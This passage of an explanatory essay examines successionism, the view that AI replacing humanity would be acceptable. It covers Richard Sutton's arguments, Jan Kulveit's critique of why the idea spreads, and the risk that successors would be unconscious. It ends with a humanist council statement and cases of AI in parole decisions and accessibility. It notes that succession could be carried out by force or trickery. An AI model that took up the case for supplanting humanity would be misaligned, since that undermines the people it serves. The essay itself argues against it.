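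Williams denied that favouring humans is like racism. Racists who have to justify themselves usually claim that the people they despise are stupid or dishonest, because even racists can see that skin colour is a poor reason. But "she's a human being" sounds like a good reason to help someone. Williams also imagined wise, fair-minded aliens who arrive, study us and conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought "Which side are you on?" was the appropriate question to ask any human who accepted their reasoning.

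Defenders of an unjust regime can ask the same question, so loyalty can't settle what is right. Kahane also makes a good case that Williams confused two ideas. Taking the cosmic point of view only means considering everything that matters, everywhere, and someone could do that even if all value came from human attitudes. But Williams's main point still holds. A mother may agree that her son is no more important than any other child and still rescue him first. Humans could likewise admit that a conscious machine matters as much as they do and still refuse to make way for it.

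This kind of partiality has limits. The mother may not injure another child to get her son a better school, and loyalty to humanity would not excuse cruelty to machines that could suffer. One way to avoid a conflict between that loyalty and our duties to machines is to build only AI to which we would have no obligations. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that we should do this, because people decide what they build as well as what their moral rules are.

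### The case for letting AI succeed us

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, is the best-known advocate of *successionism*, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading kind of being. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody governs the world or can make it agree on a single course, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level. He also argued that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, but he thinks people can be proud of it as the universe's transition from producing life by copying to producing minds by design.

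The argument that AI will inevitably take over from humans is weaker than it sounds. Countries with no common government have still agreed to limit some dangerous technologies, and clever people often work for less clever ones. Even if AI did take over eventually, that would not make it good, just as the fact that everyone dies eventually is no reason to allow murder.

The strongest case for successionism rests on what people value in humanity. They usually mention thought, love, curiosity or the capacity to suffer, and none of these obviously requires a human body. Our distant descendants will probably be very different from us even without AI, and few people think that would be a disaster. If artificial minds had these qualities to a greater degree and cared about what was best in human culture, it would be hard to explain why they should not inherit the world, especially if the last humans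 lived out their lives in comfort. The argument does not assume that more intelligence is always better. A reader of *Alignment and Succession* points out that a successionist could want copies of a particular AI system to replace people without wanting to maximise any single quantity.

Successionists often call AI systems our children. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Sutton's remark that "we don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled". Parents do control small children, however, and give up that control gradually as they learn whether the children can be trusted. Children also inherit because their parents die anyway. Being the next generation would not justify a son in seizing his mother's house while she still lived in it.

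Most people have never agreed to hand over the world, and Kulveit argues that successionists could carry out their plan mainly by force or trickery. A defender could reply that nobody voted on the Industrial Revolution either. But people could have slowed or regulated it later, and those who disliked it could still have grandchildren. After a full succession, no humans would be left to reconsider. If those who refused kept their land, their rights and some influence, most of the objection would disappear, but the result would be closer to coexistence than to replacement.

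The successors might also have no experiences. A machine could learn to talk about love from people who felt it, and scientists have no agreed way to tell whether the machine itself feels anything. If humans were the only intelligent life in the universe and unconscious machines replaced them, then even if the machines kept writing poems, the universe would lose nearly everything that Kahane thinks makes it matter.

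The possibility that AI successors would not be conscious is a strong reason to wait. If they could flourish for a hundred million years, a thousand years spent finding out whether they were conscious would take up 0.001% of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an empty future by more than about one in 100,000. Sutton could accept this calculation and reply that nobody can make the world wait, but that would be a reason to worry about succession rather than to be proud of it.

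### Why people who expect to be replaced like the idea

Kulveit, who also led the work on gradual disempowerment, asks why successionism spreads, leaving aside whether it is true. He argues that ideas often spread because they relieve a conflict in people's minds. Many people who build AI want to think of themselves as good but have heard that AI might destroy humanity. Others are sad that machines may surpass everything they are proud of. Successionism comforts both groups because it lets builders see themselves as heroes and presents being replaced as progress.

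Kulveit argues that people can put such an ideology together from ideas they already hold. Environmentalists have said that humans are a destructive species. Campaigners against racism and cruelty to animals have taught people to care about a wider circle of beings. Decades ago, the roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". Kulveit expects the ideology to appeal most to people who work near the most advanced AI, and its appeal to grow as AGI approaches.

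He offers no survey or experiment to support this. His prediction is testable, but a higher rate of successionism among AI researchers would not be enough to confirm it. They may hold the view because they know more about AI, or they may have chosen the work because they already liked the idea.

Explaining why a belief appeals to people doesn't show that it is false. Many people take comfort in believing that their children love them, and most of them are right. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he argues for that separately. If comfort counted against a belief, it would also count against the belief that humans will always be special, and against Altman's expectation that people will stay at the centre of the story. Freud used motive to explain disbelief instead, attributing people's rejection of psychoanalysis to hurt pride. Still, having a motive to believe something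 is a good reason to check the evidence more carefully.

### A humanism that does not depend on being the best

Kulveit wants defenders of humanity to stop relying on claims about what AI can't do, because they keep failing. One recent attempt at a better defence comes from a Council on AI Ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. *The New Atlantis* published the council's founding statement, *Offloading Ourselves* by Brian Boyd, in summer 2026. The statement warns that some leading builders of AI openly call for a superior intelligence to supersede humanity. It also opposes ideologies that amount to "if you can't beat 'em, join 'em", such as Altman's enthusiasm for a "merge" between people and machines.

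In the council's humanism, human excellence lies in acting deliberately and treating other people rightly. The council describes people as "rational and dependent animals", so it does not regard all dependence as a failure, but it shares Danaher's fear of passivity. Danaher begins his defence of withdrawal with the *hikikomori*, roughly half a million young Japanese who have shut themselves away at home, and suggests that despite their distress they may point towards a way to live without work. Boyd cites them as a warning of how AI could end humanity without killing anyone, by discouraging people from forming relationships and raising families.

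The council starts from ordinary people's unease about things like sermons written by AI. This method is risky because people have also felt disgust at interracial marriage and organ transplants. Boyd concedes that such feelings "may provoke more than they prove". The council's statement is more persuasive where it discusses specific cases.

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence in Louisiana for drug offences. He had a clean disciplinary record and was preparing for a parole hearing when prison officials told him that a computer-generated risk score had made him ineligible. Nothing he did could change the score. Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at Notre Dame, uses AI to describe her surroundings and to turn mathematics into practice problems that her screen reader can read aloud. The problems let her succeed in required science and mathematics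 courses. Simon's AI is far more capable than the simple formula that made Alexander ineligible for parole, and it has left her with more control over her life.
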